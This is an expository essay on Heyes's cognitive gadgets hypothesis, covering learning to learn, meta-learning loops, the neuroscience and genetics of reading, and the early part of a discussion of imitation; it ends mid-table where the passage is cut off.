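# Learning strategies learned from culture, and what they imply about agency

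## How a way of learning can itself be learned

A learning strategy is a method a person can use to learn many different things. Examples are sounding out unknown words and copying whoever is most successful at a task. People learn some of these strategies from others. Suppose a grandmother tells a child that a certain mushroom is poisonous. The child has learned a fact that helps her with that mushroom. If the grandmother teaches her to read, that changes how the child learns from then on. She can look up any mushroom in a field guide, and can learn about tides or tax law from authors she will never meet.

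The psychologist Cecilia Heyes extends this point beyond reading in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, a summary of her 2018 book. She argues that culture shapes "not only the grist but also the mills" of the mind, meaning not just beliefs and techniques but the mechanisms that process them. Literacy is the agreed example, because writing is too recent for people to have evolved genes specialised for reading. She also claims, more contentiously, that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds have a similar origin. In *Culture*, Heyes suggests that complex cognitive processes may be "fruits rather than seeds of cultural selection". Researchers on the evolution of culture had mostly assumed the reverse, that humans inherit such abilities through their genes and that culture then builds on them.

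### Gadgets and instincts

Social learning is learning assisted by contact with another agent, through any mental process. It includes both a snail following a slime trail and a student reading about calculus. Much of it requires no specialised mental processes. For example, Heyes cites laboratory tests in which red-footed tortoises, which live alone in the wild, learned readily from social cues. Cultural learning is the part of social learning that uses mental processes specialised for passing information from person to person, such as those that bring the learner's version of the information closer to the teacher's. Heyes counts five abilities as cultural learning: choosing whom to learn from, imitation, teaching, language, and mindreading, which means ascribing beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone.

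The dispute is about where the specialised processes came from. A cognitive instinct, a term Heyes takes from Steven Pinker, is a specialised mental mechanism whose design people inherit genetically. A cognitive gadget is a mental mechanism whose useful design comes mainly from cultural evolution, though Heyes accepts that genes and environment both contribute to every trait.

She also uses "cultural evolution" in a fairly strong sense that includes cultural selection, in which a socially inherited trait becomes more common because its bearers pass it to more learners. Some writers use the term for any change over time in how human groups differ, and others only for changes that are the sum of many episodes of social learning. A mental mechanism spreads by cultural selection when the people who have it get "more students, not just more babies". The students may be the bearers' own children,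 unrelated members of the next generation, or people of the same age. Critics doubt that this process can build and preserve a mental ability, and separate evidence is needed to settle that question.

Besides literacy and the five forms of cultural learning, the proposed gadgets include causal reasoning, episodic memory (memory for particular past events) and morality, and she has since made a similar case for norm-following. Support for these proposals is uneven. The book has detailed case studies of only four gadgets: selective social learning, imitation, mindreading and language. The summary lists causal reasoning and episodic memory as work still to do.

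### The starter kit

According to Heyes, children build the gadgets using a genetically inherited "starter kit", the temperament, attention biases and general learning ability they bring to their first encounters with other people. She thinks the human kit differs from a chimpanzee's in small ways that have large effects when a child grows up among skilled adults.

One difference between humans and other apes is temperament. Humans tolerate each other's company better and care more about social rewards, which gives a child access to many teachers besides its mother. Part of the evidence comes from skulls, which show that human faces have become more feminine in shape over the last 200,000 years. Comparisons with domesticated animals suggest that this reflects a fall in the activity of male hormones and in aggression. The inference from bone to behaviour is indirect, but the direction of the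 change is plausible.

Attention biases then direct the child to other people and what they are looking at. Newborns turn their heads further to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than synthetic sounds of similar pitch. From two to four months, babies shift their attention to where someone else's eyes are pointing. Later in the first year they do so more readily if the person has first made eye contact. Some researchers think these biases are a series of genetic adaptations that switch on one after another. Heyes argues that ordinary reinforcement could produce the whole series from the early preference for faces, because social rewards tend to follow eye contact, and a person who makes eye contact and then looks elsewhere is usually looking at something interesting.

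The kit's last component is general learning power. Associative learning, by which animals track which events predict which, occurs in every animal group where researchers have looked for it. Heyes thinks it likely that humans form associations faster than other apes and form more of them in parallel. She has firmer, anatomical evidence for a human advantage in executive control, the ability to hold back a response, keep information in mind and switch between tasks. The prefrontal cortex, which is central to these functions, is disproportionately large in humans compared with chimpanzees. She grants that much of this advantage still comes from experience and culture.

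*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) presents a model for animals in general with a similar division of labour. In the model, natural selection acts mainly on genes that affect the mechanisms of learning and attention, and these mechanisms build a network of associations during the animal's life. The model makes the starter-kit idea more credible as a general pattern, but it cannot show that human abilities arose this way.

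### Telling the three sources apart

To separate the effects of genes, individual experience and culture, Heyes begins with an argument that Noam Chomsky made famous in the study of grammar. Poverty of the stimulus means that a child's surroundings contain too little usable information to explain an ability the child develops, so genes must have supplied the rest. When there is wealth of the stimulus, the surroundings contain enough information that the child could have learned the ability from them.

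Wealth leaves open whether children work out the ability for themselves or get it from their culture, so the next step is to see what the ability varies with. If it varies with experience that a child could gather alone, or through the simple social learning found in many animals, individual learning is the better explanation. If it varies with information available only through cultural learning, such as what the adults around the child know and teach, the evidence favours culture. Researchers can compare ages, individuals or groups within a population, different populations, or species. They can also train people and see whether the ability changes.

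Faces illustrate the first two outcomes. Newborns prefer face-like patterns before they have had much chance to learn to, which suggests that the preference is genetic. Recognising a face as a whole, instead of feature by feature, depends on having seen many faces, but nobody has to teach it. Reading differs from both because people who can already read have to teach it.

The test is less decisive in harder cases. Even if the information was available, the child may not have used it, or may have needed an inherited predisposition to use it. Parents who talk a lot to their children also share genes with them, so a correlation within families may have a genetic cause. Training studies avoid that problem, but they show what can change an ability, which may not be what normally builds it.

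Language is a good example of the difficulty. Heyes cites studies in which adults often corrected children's grammatical errors and the children used the corrections, as evidence against the claim that children hear too little to learn grammar. Other studies suggest that people learn real grammars with the same general ability to learn sequences that they use on artificial ones. Defenders of inherited grammar can reply that these studies concern how people use language (performance), not their underlying knowledge of it (competence). Heyes, who describes herself as an outsider to the field, thinks the cultural account has the stronger positive evidence but writes that the divide "no longer appears to be resolvable by empirical means". If she is right that evidence can't settle the question, neither side should treat language as its best case.

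In *The cultural evolution of teaching*, Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) apply the gadget idea to teaching. Some of the evidence they review supports the view that teaching is an instinct. Eighteen-month-olds, for example, will point out the right location to an adult who is about to look in the wrong place. In industrialised societies, three-year-olds teach mostly by demonstration and short commands, and five- and six-year-olds explain more in words, but these societies have a great deal of schooling. Elsewhere, how adults teach and how children come to teach both vary considerably, which fits the idea that children build the skill from the teaching they receive. Brandl and colleagues predict that children who were never taught would not teach, or would teach only in the simple ways other animals do. Nobody could test this directly, so the case depends on comparisons between societies.

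### Bateson's curves and Harlow's monkeys

The general idea that learning can improve later learning is much older than the gadget hypothesis. In *Learning to Learn*, Thomas (2019) traces it to at least the 1890s, when psychologists discussed it under names such as "transfer of training".

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson clearly defined learning to learn in a 1942 essay, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972). When someone memorises a list of nonsense syllables, the number of correct answers rises from trial to trial, and the slope of this learning curve is the rate of "proto-learning". If the same person then memorises more lists, each curve tends to be a little steeper than the one before. This change in steepness is "deutero-learning". Bateson's graphs of these curves were hypothetical.

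*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) describes an experiment on learning to learn that Harry Harlow published in 1949. A monkey saw two objects and had a few trials to find out which one earned a reward. It then got a new pair. The monkey could only guess on the first trial with each pair, but the result of that guess showed which object to choose from then on. Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 of these problems. They chose correctly on the second trial 52 per cent of the time in the first eight problems, which is close to chance, and more than 90 per cent of the time in the last 112.

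The monkeys had learned to keep choosing an object if it brought a reward and otherwise to switch, a procedure that a student of Harlow's later described as "win-stay, lose-shift". Harlow called the result a learning set. The monkeys could not have carried over an answer, because the objects changed and a feature of the right object in one problem might belong to the wrong object in the next. Harlow doubted that the animals still remembered much about the individual problems, but he seems to have been wrong. In one later study that Medin reviews, monkeys with extensive training still chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time after gaps of one to seven months.

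Medin argues that this behaviour does not require an explicit rule, and that the animals could be generalising from one problem to the next based on the rewards they had come to expect. The training also had to be varied. Monkeys that spent 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects later did about as well on new problems as monkeys with no such practice. Rats show the effect too. Thomas reports an experiment with scented balls in which three rats averaged 81 per cent correct on the second trials of problems 16 to 60. Learning to learn therefore does not require culture, so its existence in humans is not evidence for gadgets.

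Bateson later sorted learning into levels by the errors each corrects. In zero learning the response is fixed, as when someone hears the factory whistle and knows it is noon. Learning I corrects choices within a fixed set of alternatives. Learning II changes that set, or how the learner divides experience into types of situation. Learning III changes the process of Learning II. He doubted that any adult organism reaches a fourth level alone, but thought that evolution and individual development together do.

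A porpoise in Gregory Bateson's book moved from the first level of learning to the second, which he calls Learning II. Her trainer rewarded a different behaviour in each session. For fourteen sessions she mostly repeated whatever had earned the last reward. In the fifteenth she performed eight conspicuous acts, four of which observers had never seen in her species. Learning II can also do harm. An animal used to getting food whatever it does may never try the actions that a new situation calls for.

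Laboratory animals acquire such habits through long series of similar problems. Bateson saw that people also pick up ways of approaching a problem from personal example and tone of voice, and through language, art and technology. This is already close to Heyes's gadget hypothesis, which adds cultural selection to explain why the habits people receive should be any good.

### Loops within loops

Researchers in machine learning call learning to learn "meta-learning", and a little notation makes its structure plain. Let *s* stand for what a learner currently knows about a task and *x* for a new piece of experience. Learning applies an update rule *U* that turns the old state into a new one:

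*s*(new) = *U*(*s*, *x*; *φ*)

The symbol *φ* stands for the settings of the rule, such as what the learner attends to and how quickly it changes its mind. In ordinary learning *s* changes and *φ* stays as it is. Meta-learning adds a slower, outer process *V*, which adjusts the settings in the light of *r*, the learner's results over a whole task or many tasks:

*φ*(new) = *V*(*φ*, *r*)

For Harlow's monkeys, *s* is the knowledge of which object brings the reward, and it changes within a single problem. The habit of choosing the same object again after a reward and switching after a miss is part of *φ*, and it took many problems to form. The grandmother changes the child's *s* when she tells the child which mushroom is poisonous, and changes *φ* when she teaches the child to read.

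There can be more than two loops. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes three. Over generations, evolution shapes broad expectations, such as how objects move. During its lifetime, an animal or person learns the general structure of a type of task, such as finding the way around cities. Within a single task, the learner adapts quickly, for instance to find a particular restaurant in a new city. Each slower loop speeds up learning in the one inside it. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) compares evolution to "pre-training" a machine learning system on a large body of data before giving it a specific task.

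*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2023) simulates three such loops. The learner is a network of 70 artificial neurons. In each trial, it receives two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1. One task, for example, is to report whether the two signals match. Each task assigns one of the two answers to each of the four possible pairs of signals, which makes sixteen tasks in all.

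The innermost loop is a single trial. The network has to hold the first signal in memory until the second arrives, and it does so in the ongoing activity of its neurons. The middle loop is a "lifetime" of 400 trials on one task, during which the connections between neurons change. The strength of each connection is

*W* + *ΠP*

where *W* is its innate strength, *P* is the part acquired during the lifetime, and *Π* is an inherited number that sets how much the acquired part counts. The program nudges the activity of neurons at random and keeps a fading trace, *H*, of which nudges coincided with which inputs. After each answer it updates the acquired part:

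*P*(new) = *P* + *ηRH*

Here *η* is a fixed learning rate and *R* is a reward signal equal to minus the size of the error. A large error therefore pushes the connections away from the nudges that came before it.

The outermost loop is a simulated evolution of *W* and *Π*. In each of 1,000 generations, the program tested 500 mutated versions of the network, scored each by its errors in the last 100 trials of its lifetime, and shifted the inherited values towards those of the versions that did better. Miconi kept the matching task and its mirror image out of this process, leaving fourteen tasks for evolution. Before evolution, networks with random innate connections and the same rule for changing them learned little in 400 trials. Afterwards, they learned the matching task, which no ancestor had met. The networks could change with experience from the start, but evolution had to shape those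 changes before they produced learning. The tasks are tiny, however, and the new one comes from the same small family as the others.

### Culture as a middle loop

In this simulation *P* goes back to zero at the start of every lifetime. Whatever a network has learned disappears with it, and only its error score affects later generations. Nor is culture among the loops that Wang describes. Adding it means letting what some learners have acquired shape how others come to learn. In the notation above, a person's settings would be the outcome of a process of development, *D*:

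*φ* = *D*(*g*, *e*, *c*)

Here *g* stands for genes, *e* for the person's own experience of the world, and *c* for what other people do, say, write and make. Those who believe in cognitive instincts trace the useful design of human learning mainly to *g*. Heyes traces much of it to *c*, and her test of poverty and wealth is a way to find out which term contributes most to a given ability. The cultural term also changes over generations, because learners become parents, teachers and authors, and some ways of learning spread to more pupils than others.

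| Loop | Timescale | What changes | Where the result resides | Counterpart in Miconi's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | Many biological generations | Inherited structure and general learning power | Genomes | *W* and *Π* |
| Culture | Years to millennia | Shared ways of learning | Other people and artefacts | None |
| One lifetime | Days to decades | One learner's skills and knowledge | One brain | *P* |
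| One task | Seconds to hours | Information needed at the moment | Mostly current brain activity | Neural activity |

This arrangement places culture differently from a well-known scheme by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) summarises. Dennett pictures a tower of methods for generating and testing possibilities, ranked by sophistication. Genetic mutation is at the bottom, reinforcement learning and predictive models come above it, and social learning through culture is at the top. The loops are instead ordered by speed, and culture lies outside the individual's learning because it helps determine how the individual learns.

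Culture is also an imprecise way to pass on what people learn. Griffiths points out that one machine can copy what it has learned directly to another, whereas human brains have no such connection, so people have to rely on language, teaching, pictures and writing. Each child therefore has to develop a mental mechanism anew, through repeated dealings with people who already have it. Heyes thinks the repetition makes up for some of the imprecision, since children hear the same stories many times, usually from more than one person.

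Because the store lies outside the genome, it can grow quickly. Reading went from nonexistent to nearly universal in about six thousand years, and people of the same age can pass a technique to one another without waiting for a new generation. The store is also easier to lose. Heyes warns that wars and epidemics could destroy both know-how and the means of acquiring it. Children born after such a disaster would still have the starter kit, but they would not learn to read if no one around them could read or work out how to revive the skill.

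The loops also differ in what decides which settings survive. Miconi chose an error score, and the simulated evolution reduced it. Nobody sets such a score for cultural selection. A way of learning becomes common when the people who use it pass it on to more people, which can happen whether or not it benefits those people, so we can't tell from its spread whose goals it serves.

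## Reading

Heyes and her critics agree that reading comes from culture, since writing is only five or six thousand years old. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (2025) points out that reading became widespread in most societies only in the last few hundred years. Few of our ancestors, then, could read. A useful gene can spread within a few thousand years, as the variants that let adults digest milk did, but those variants only prolonged the production of an existing enzyme. A new mechanism for reading would be a far bigger change.

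Skilled readers recognise a familiar word in a fraction of a second, whether they want to or not, partly using a brain area that responds more strongly to writing than to other images. Literacy training produces both this automatic recognition and the brain area's stronger response to writing. Heyes describes the training as a set of social interactions (demonstrations, instructions, feedback and encouragement) that gradually lead a child to process print more like the people around her.

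### Sounding out and looking up

A child learning an alphabet first has to tell the letters apart and link them to sounds. She then says the sounds in order and blends them into a word, which she may already know from speech. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) tested a short course of such lessons by randomly assigning 48 children aged about five to one of two summer camps. One camp taught letters, their sounds and how to blend them. The other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening, without any text. After 30 hours of lessons over two weeks, the children in the letter group knew more letters and could pronounce more three-letter nonsense words, while the other group had improved at neither. Nobody could have memorised the nonsense words beforehand, so the children must have learned a method.

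In the dual-route model, which Max Coltheart and colleagues set out in detail in 2001, a skilled reader uses this method alongside memory. One route turns letters into sounds by rule, from left to right. The other looks up the whole word in a mental store of familiar spellings and retrieves its pronunciation. Both routes start as soon as the reader sees the word.

Both routes give the right pronunciation of a regular word such as *mint*. The rule route gives each of the four letters its usual sound, and the look-up route finds the whole word in the store. Because the routes agree, the reader can say the word quickly. For the irregular word *pint*, the rules produce something that rhymes with *mint*, while the look-up route retrieves the correct pronunciation, with the vowel of *pie*. The reader has to settle this conflict, which takes slightly longer, especially if the word is rare. An invented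 word such as *zint* isn't in the store, so the reader depends on the rules alone.

Some of the evidence for two routes comes from people with brain injuries. People with surface dyslexia tend to read *pint* as if it rhymed with *mint*, but they read invented words well. People with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words, including irregular ones, but struggle with invented words. Critics of the model reply that a single network, with no separate rules or word list, can learn both the regular patterns and the exceptions from practice, and that different kinds of damage to it can produce errors like these. The anatomy is compatible with a division of labour. *The reading brain*, a review from February 2026, reports that the brain region most closely associated with print connects to two pathways, one suited to mapping spelling onto pronunciation and the other to mapping whole words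 onto their meaning.

Heyes instead uses the model to describe precisely how mechanisms differ from person to person, because cultural selection requires such differences. For example, one reader may be able to read only regular words aloud, while another can also read irregular ones.

### Why print has a regular place in the brain

The brain region associated with print is the visual word form area, or word area for short. It lies on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, in nearly the same place in almost everyone who can read. This consistency is surprising because no genes are specific to reading. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed an explanation they call neuronal recycling, in which a new cultural skill uses a brain circuit that already does something similar, and practice then adapts the circuit. On their account, reading develops among the regions that identify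 objects and faces because recognising letters resembles recognising other shapes. Since the circuit already had uses, the new skill should compete with them for space.

Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, lists three properties that make this site suitable: it responds well to whatever is at the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest; it lies along a pathway in which recognition depends less and less on details such as an object's size or position; and it has relatively direct fibres to the brain's language areas. None of these properties depends on a particular script, and in *A universal reading network and its modulation by writing system*, typical French and Chinese readers had a word area in the same groove of the left hemisphere. Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019), in *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, used an artificial alphabet in which pictures of houses stood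 for the sounds of English. Houses normally activate a different region most strongly, yet learning to read with them still relied on the word area. The location seems to depend more on linking shapes to language than on what the shapes look like.

The site of the word area has unusual connections before a child can read. Researchers scanned 14 children at age five, before any of them could read, and again at eight, when all of them could. At eight, every child had a word area. At five, the same patch of brain responded no more to letters than to faces or invented letter shapes, although a nearby region already responded more strongly to faces. For 11 of the children, the researchers also had scans of the nerve fibres at age five. For each child, they trained a model on the other children to predict later brain activity from these fibres, then used it to predict where that child's word area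 would appear. The predictions were off by an average of 1.3 millimetres, which is precise, though the sample was small.

*Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) found signs of the same arrangement in babies scanned within a week of birth. Activity in the language regions was already more strongly correlated with activity at the future site of the word area than with activity in neighbouring visual areas. The connections also seem to change as children learn. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill*, published in February 2026, compared five- and six-year-olds who had begun to read with others who had not. The beginners had stronger connections with the emerging word area, while the pre-readers' connections went more often to a region further back that handles simpler visual features.

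Heyes writes that nobody thinks people genetically inherit "specific predispositions" to develop the machinery of reading. The newborns' connections are a predisposition of some kind, but they can't have evolved for reading. They probably serve some older purpose, such as linking the sight of a thing to its name. The connections help explain where the word area develops, but it responds to writing because of lessons and practice.

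### What literacy changes, and whether faces lose out

Schools teach much besides reading, so comparing people who went to school with people who did not is a poor way to find out what reading does to the brain. For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) therefore included adults who had learned to read without having gone to school as children. They scanned 63 people in Portugal and Brazil, of whom 10 were illiterate, 22 had become literate as adults and 31 had learned to read at school. Eleven of the schooled readers had a similar social and economic background to the illiterate group.

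The better people could read, the more strongly the word area responded to strings of letters, and reading skill accounted for almost half of the variation in this response. Most of the increase came between illiterate adults and people who had learned to read as adults, and the response levelled off after that. Written sentences also activated nearly the whole left-hemisphere network for spoken language, but only in people who could read. Literacy affected even one of the first stages of vision. Readers responded more strongly than non-readers to horizontal chequerboards but not to vertical ones, presumably because they had spent years looking along lines of text. Almost all these effects were present in those who had learned as adults, so the brain can still adapt to reading after childhood.

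Dehaene and colleagues also found some of the competition that the recycling hypothesis predicts. At the site of the word area, faces produced a weaker response in the schooled readers than in the illiterate adults from similar backgrounds. The reduction was modest and appeared only in the cortex some distance around the spots that responded most to faces. It was clearest in people who had learned to read as children. Dehaene and colleagues suggested that good readers might be worse at recognising faces, but they did not test this.

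Later work has made this possibility look less likely. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned more than ninety adults in northern India, from non-readers to fluent readers. Literacy did not reduce the response to faces or other objects, and in early visual areas it strengthened the response to images other than text. The patterns of activity for text and for faces were more alike in readers than in non-readers. Falk Huettig, who helped to lead the research, describes the word area as "overlaid" on its neighbours and says that it still responds to other kinds of image (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, 2019).

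Studies that follow children as they learn to read can show what the word area responded to before. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school. Cortex next to the face area had responded weakly to pictures of tools, and it kept this response while gaining a stronger one to words. Yeatman and colleagues also found no trade-off in the summer-camp trial, where children in the letter group whose response to words increased tended to show an increased response to faces as well. However, two weeks was too short to produce a clear preference for words, and part of the difference between the two camps came from an unexplained fall in the other group's response to words. Yeatman and colleagues also cite a study that did find a trade-off, in which word areas expanded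 over several years of primary school as areas that respond to pictures of limbs shrank.

Dehaene and Cohen were right that reading reuses parts of the visual system that had older functions. The evidence that this comes at the expense of face recognition is weak. If reading does compete for brain tissue, it may be for nearby tissue whose function is less fixed.

### Hearing the sounds in words

Learning to read also changes what people notice in speech. To use the rule route, a reader has to treat a spoken word as a series of separate sounds, which is harder than it seems to people who can already read. Morais, Cary and colleagues (1979), in *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?*, tested 60 adults from a poor farming area of Portugal. Half were illiterate, and half had learned to read at 15 or later. Participants had to add or remove a sound at the start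 of a word. During practice, for example, *purso* became *urso*, the Portuguese for "bear". In the most important trials, both the starting word and the answer were meaningless, so nobody could succeed by guessing a familiar word that sounded similar.

On these trials the illiterate adults were right 19 per cent of the time and the readers 72 per cent. Half of the illiterate adults, but none of the readers, got every trial wrong. The illiterate adults performed at about the level of Belgian children near the start of their first year of school, and the readers at about the level of children near the start of their second. A general difficulty with following instructions does not explain the result, because another group of illiterate adults from the same area could reverse two syllables 48 per cent of the time but two single sounds only 9 per cent of the time. Nobody assigned the participants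 to literacy classes at random, so people with a better ear for speech may have been more likely to attend or persist, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to that alone.

Morais and colleagues concluded that awareness of single sounds develops together with reading, each helping the other, rather than through age and ordinary talk. In a review that also covers people literate in non-alphabetic scripts, Morais attributes this awareness specifically to learning an alphabet.

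It is less clear whether literacy changes how people process speech when they are only listening. Dehaene and colleagues found that, as adults heard spoken sentences, activity in an area involved in analysing speech sounds was roughly twice as high in those who could read as in those who could not. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How does literacy affect speech processing?*, did not find this effect among 91 Hindi speakers, even in 22 illiterate adults scanned again after six months of lessons. In the readers, areas that process speech sounds were instead more closely connected with areas that control handwriting. Hindi is written in Devanagari, whose basic characters stand for a consonant together with a vowel, so readers may have less need to pick out single sounds. The original finding may also have been less general than it looked, and a study of a single script can't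 decide between these explanations.

### Learning new words without a teacher

Sounding out is a learning strategy because a child can use it to learn the spelling of one new word after another. The psychologist David Share described how this works in his self-teaching hypothesis, which he set out most fully in 1995.

Suppose a girl knows the word *lantern* from conversation but has never seen it written. When she meets it in a story, she sounds it out and gets close to a word she knows. If her attempt is slightly off, the rest of the sentence helps her correct it. She now sees the letters with the right pronunciation in mind, so she can store the two together. After a few such meetings, and sometimes after only one, she recognises *lantern* at sight. In the dual-route model, the rule route has trained the look-up route. Children can learn to read words this way without a teacher, which matters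 because they come across far more new words than anyone could teach them one by one.

In the notation of the last section, teachers work mostly on *φ*, how the child learns. She can then keep updating *s*, what she knows, for the rest of her life.

Share tested the hypothesis in 1999 with Hebrew-speaking children in their second year of school. They read short stories aloud, each of which contained an invented name for something such as a town or an animal. Hebrew has several pairs of letters that sound alike, so Share could spell each name in two ways without changing its sound. An English equivalent would be *slurst* and *slirst*. Three days later, the children picked out the spelling they had read more often than they picked the other one. They also read it aloud faster and were more likely to use it when they wrote the name. Since both spellings sounded the same, the children must have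 remembered the letters.

The children might have learned the spellings just by looking at them. To check this, Share showed other children the invented words in conditions that made sounding out difficult, and they learned much less. Further experiments ruled out the shorter viewing time and the absence of a story as explanations. Other researchers have since found similar learning in children who read English, whose spelling is much less regular. Their results also suggest that learning a spelling depends on more than sounding out the word. In experiments by Kate Nation and colleagues, children who were better at decoding learned more spellings overall, but whether a child had decoded a particular word correctly poorly predicted whether she would remember its spelling. Knowing common letter patterns probably helps too.

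### Why a cultural skill can be highly heritable

Among schoolchildren in rich countries, twin studies often attribute more than half of the variation in reading ability to genetic differences. At first sight this contradicts the idea that people inherit reading from their culture. The contradiction disappears once it is clear what heritability measures. It is the share of the differences between people, in a particular population, that goes with differences in their genes:

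*h*² = *V*(genetic) / *V*(total)

*V* stands for variance, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Researchers can estimate the ratio by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate is twice the difference between the two groups' correlations in scores. If identical twins' reading scores correlated at 0.80 and fraternal twins' at 0.45, the estimated heritability would be 2 × (0.80 − 0.45), or 0.70. The method assumes that fraternal twins' surroundings are as similar as identical twins'.

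Suppose every child in a town goes to school. Scores on a reading test average 60 and have a variance of 100, of which 70 is genetic, so heritability is 0.7. If an equal number of children who have never had the chance to learn are added, and all of them score 0, the average falls to 30 and the total variance rises to 950, most of it from the gap between the two groups. Genetic differences account for at most 35 of that, less than 4 per cent, although nobody's genes have changed. Reading is highly heritable in the first population because schooling has removed most of the differences in opportunity, so genes account for much of the variation that remains.

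Something similar happens with real twins. Stefan Samuelsson, Brian Byrne and colleagues followed twins in Australia, the United States and Scandinavia through their first years of school. At the end of kindergarten, genetic differences explained much more of the variation in reading in Australia, where formal teaching had begun, than in Scandinavia, where it had hardly started. A year later, when all the children had had reading lessons, the estimates of genetic influence were high in all three places. Genes can also act partly through culture. A child who finds sounding out easy is likely to read more, which gives her more chances to teach herself new words.

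Dyslexia, a persistent difficulty in learning to read words, also runs in families, and geneticists have linked it to many common variants, each with a small effect. Mitchell, Yablonski and colleagues (2025), in *Small or absent Visual Word Form Area is a trait of dyslexia*, compared 59 children who had dyslexia with 24 typical readers. They detected the rear part of the word area in 65 per cent of the children with dyslexia and 96 per cent of the typical readers, and on average it was less than a third as large in the children with dyslexia. The areas that respond to faces showed no such deficit. A course of intensive teaching then improved the reading of 44 children with dyslexia, and their word areas grew.

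The difference between the groups remained after 40 days of teaching. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that an average child with dyslexia would need about 255 days to catch up with typical readers, and that the child's word area would probably still be smaller then. The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, but such a short course gives little support for that assumption. The scans also don't show whether the small word areas came from genes or from years of reading less than other children. The growth does show that teaching can change this part of the brain even in children who find reading hardest.

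People inherit genetic differences that affect how easily they learn to read, probably through memory, attention and perception of speech. It doesn't follow that any of these genes evolved for reading.

### What reading can prove about older abilities

Reading weakens several arguments for cognitive instincts. An ability can look innate because it occupies the same part of the brain in almost everyone, works quickly and without effort, varies with people's genes, or fails in some people whose other abilities are intact. Reading has all of these features, yet its specialised machinery comes from culture. If imitation or mindreading has them too, that alone does not show it is an instinct.

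It doesn't show that the ability is a gadget either. The main reason for ruling out genes for reading is that writing is so recent. Imitation and speech are far older, so natural selection had much more time to work on them. Every known society has had speech, but most had no writing, and children learn to talk without the years of deliberate lessons that most of them need for reading. Heyes compares learning to understand other minds with learning to read print, but a child who starts to read can already talk and recognise objects. We can learn little about where these abilities came from by seeing how easily culture adds a new mechanism to them.

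Reading is also imperfect evidence for cultural selection. It proves that people can pass on a mental mechanism through teaching, but not that selection among competing versions gave the mechanism its useful design, since some of that design was deliberate. King Sejong of Korea introduced an alphabet in the fifteenth century so that ordinary people could learn to read more easily, and he shaped several of its consonants to show the position of the tongue or lips.

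## Imitation

Psychologists use "imitation" more narrowly than most people do, to mean watching another person and copying how they move the parts of their body relative to one another. A boy who clasps his hands behind his back because he sees his grandfather standing that way is imitating him, but a boy who only follows his grandfather into the garden isn't. Imitation is a learning strategy because children can use it to learn a wave, a dance step or a way of holding a chisel.

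### The correspondence problem

When a boy copies his grandfather's pose, hands clasped behind his back, he can't see his own back or hands, but he feels a slight pull in his shoulders. What he saw and what he feels have nothing obvious in common, yet his brain finds the movement that makes his pose look like his grandfather's. Psychologists call the question of how it does this the correspondence problem. Faces are the hardest case, because a baby can watch its own hands and hear its own voice but can't see its own smile without a mirror.

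In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore published experiments suggesting that babies are born able to imitate. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of them, with babies 12 to 17 days old. An adult kept a neutral face for 90 seconds, then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips four times in 15 seconds. The baby then had 20 seconds to respond. Six students who didn't know which gesture the baby had seen watched the videos and ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be imitating each one. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that the babies were matching what they saw.

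They later developed a theory called active intermodal matching, which holds that a newborn's brain represents seen and felt movements in a single code. The code records how parts of the body are placed relative to one another, such as a tongue beyond the lips. The baby can then compare its own position with the adult's and correct itself over several attempts. Heyes objects that the theory does not specify how a brain gets from the sight of a face to this code, or from the code to a movement. Some researchers identify the innate device with mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. This still leaves unexplained how the cells come to match seeing an action with performing it.

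### How seeing and doing could become linked

Heyes and Elizabeth Ray proposed that people learn the matches between sights and movements one at a time. At first, the sight of a smile and the movement of smiling are not connected in a baby's brain. If the baby often sees a smile while smiling, a link forms, and later the sight alone tends to activate the movement. The link makes it possible to imitate a smile but does not force anyone to do so.

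A baby can get the necessary experience by watching her own hands as she moves them. For her face, she needs a mirror or another person. Adults often copy babies' expressions, and *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* (Michon, Zamorano-Abramson and Aboitiz, 2022) reviews studies which found that mothers copy their babies' expressions more than their babies copy theirs. A baby can also see other people do what she is doing, as when a family claps along to a song.

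Heyes thinks these links form through the ordinary associative learning found throughout the animal kingdom. The best-known description of it is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals:

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *V* is the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome, and Δ*V* is how much it changes in one trial. *λ* is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is zero on trials where the outcome doesn't happen. Σ*V* is the total strength of all the cues present, and measures how much the learner already expected the outcome. The difference in brackets is the learner's surprise. *α* and *β* represent how noticeable the cue and the outcome are, and together they set the speed of learning.

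Let the cue be the sight of a smile and the outcome be the baby's own smiling. If *αβ* is 0.2 and *λ* is 1, the link grows like this:

| Pairing | Strength before | Surprise | Gain | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
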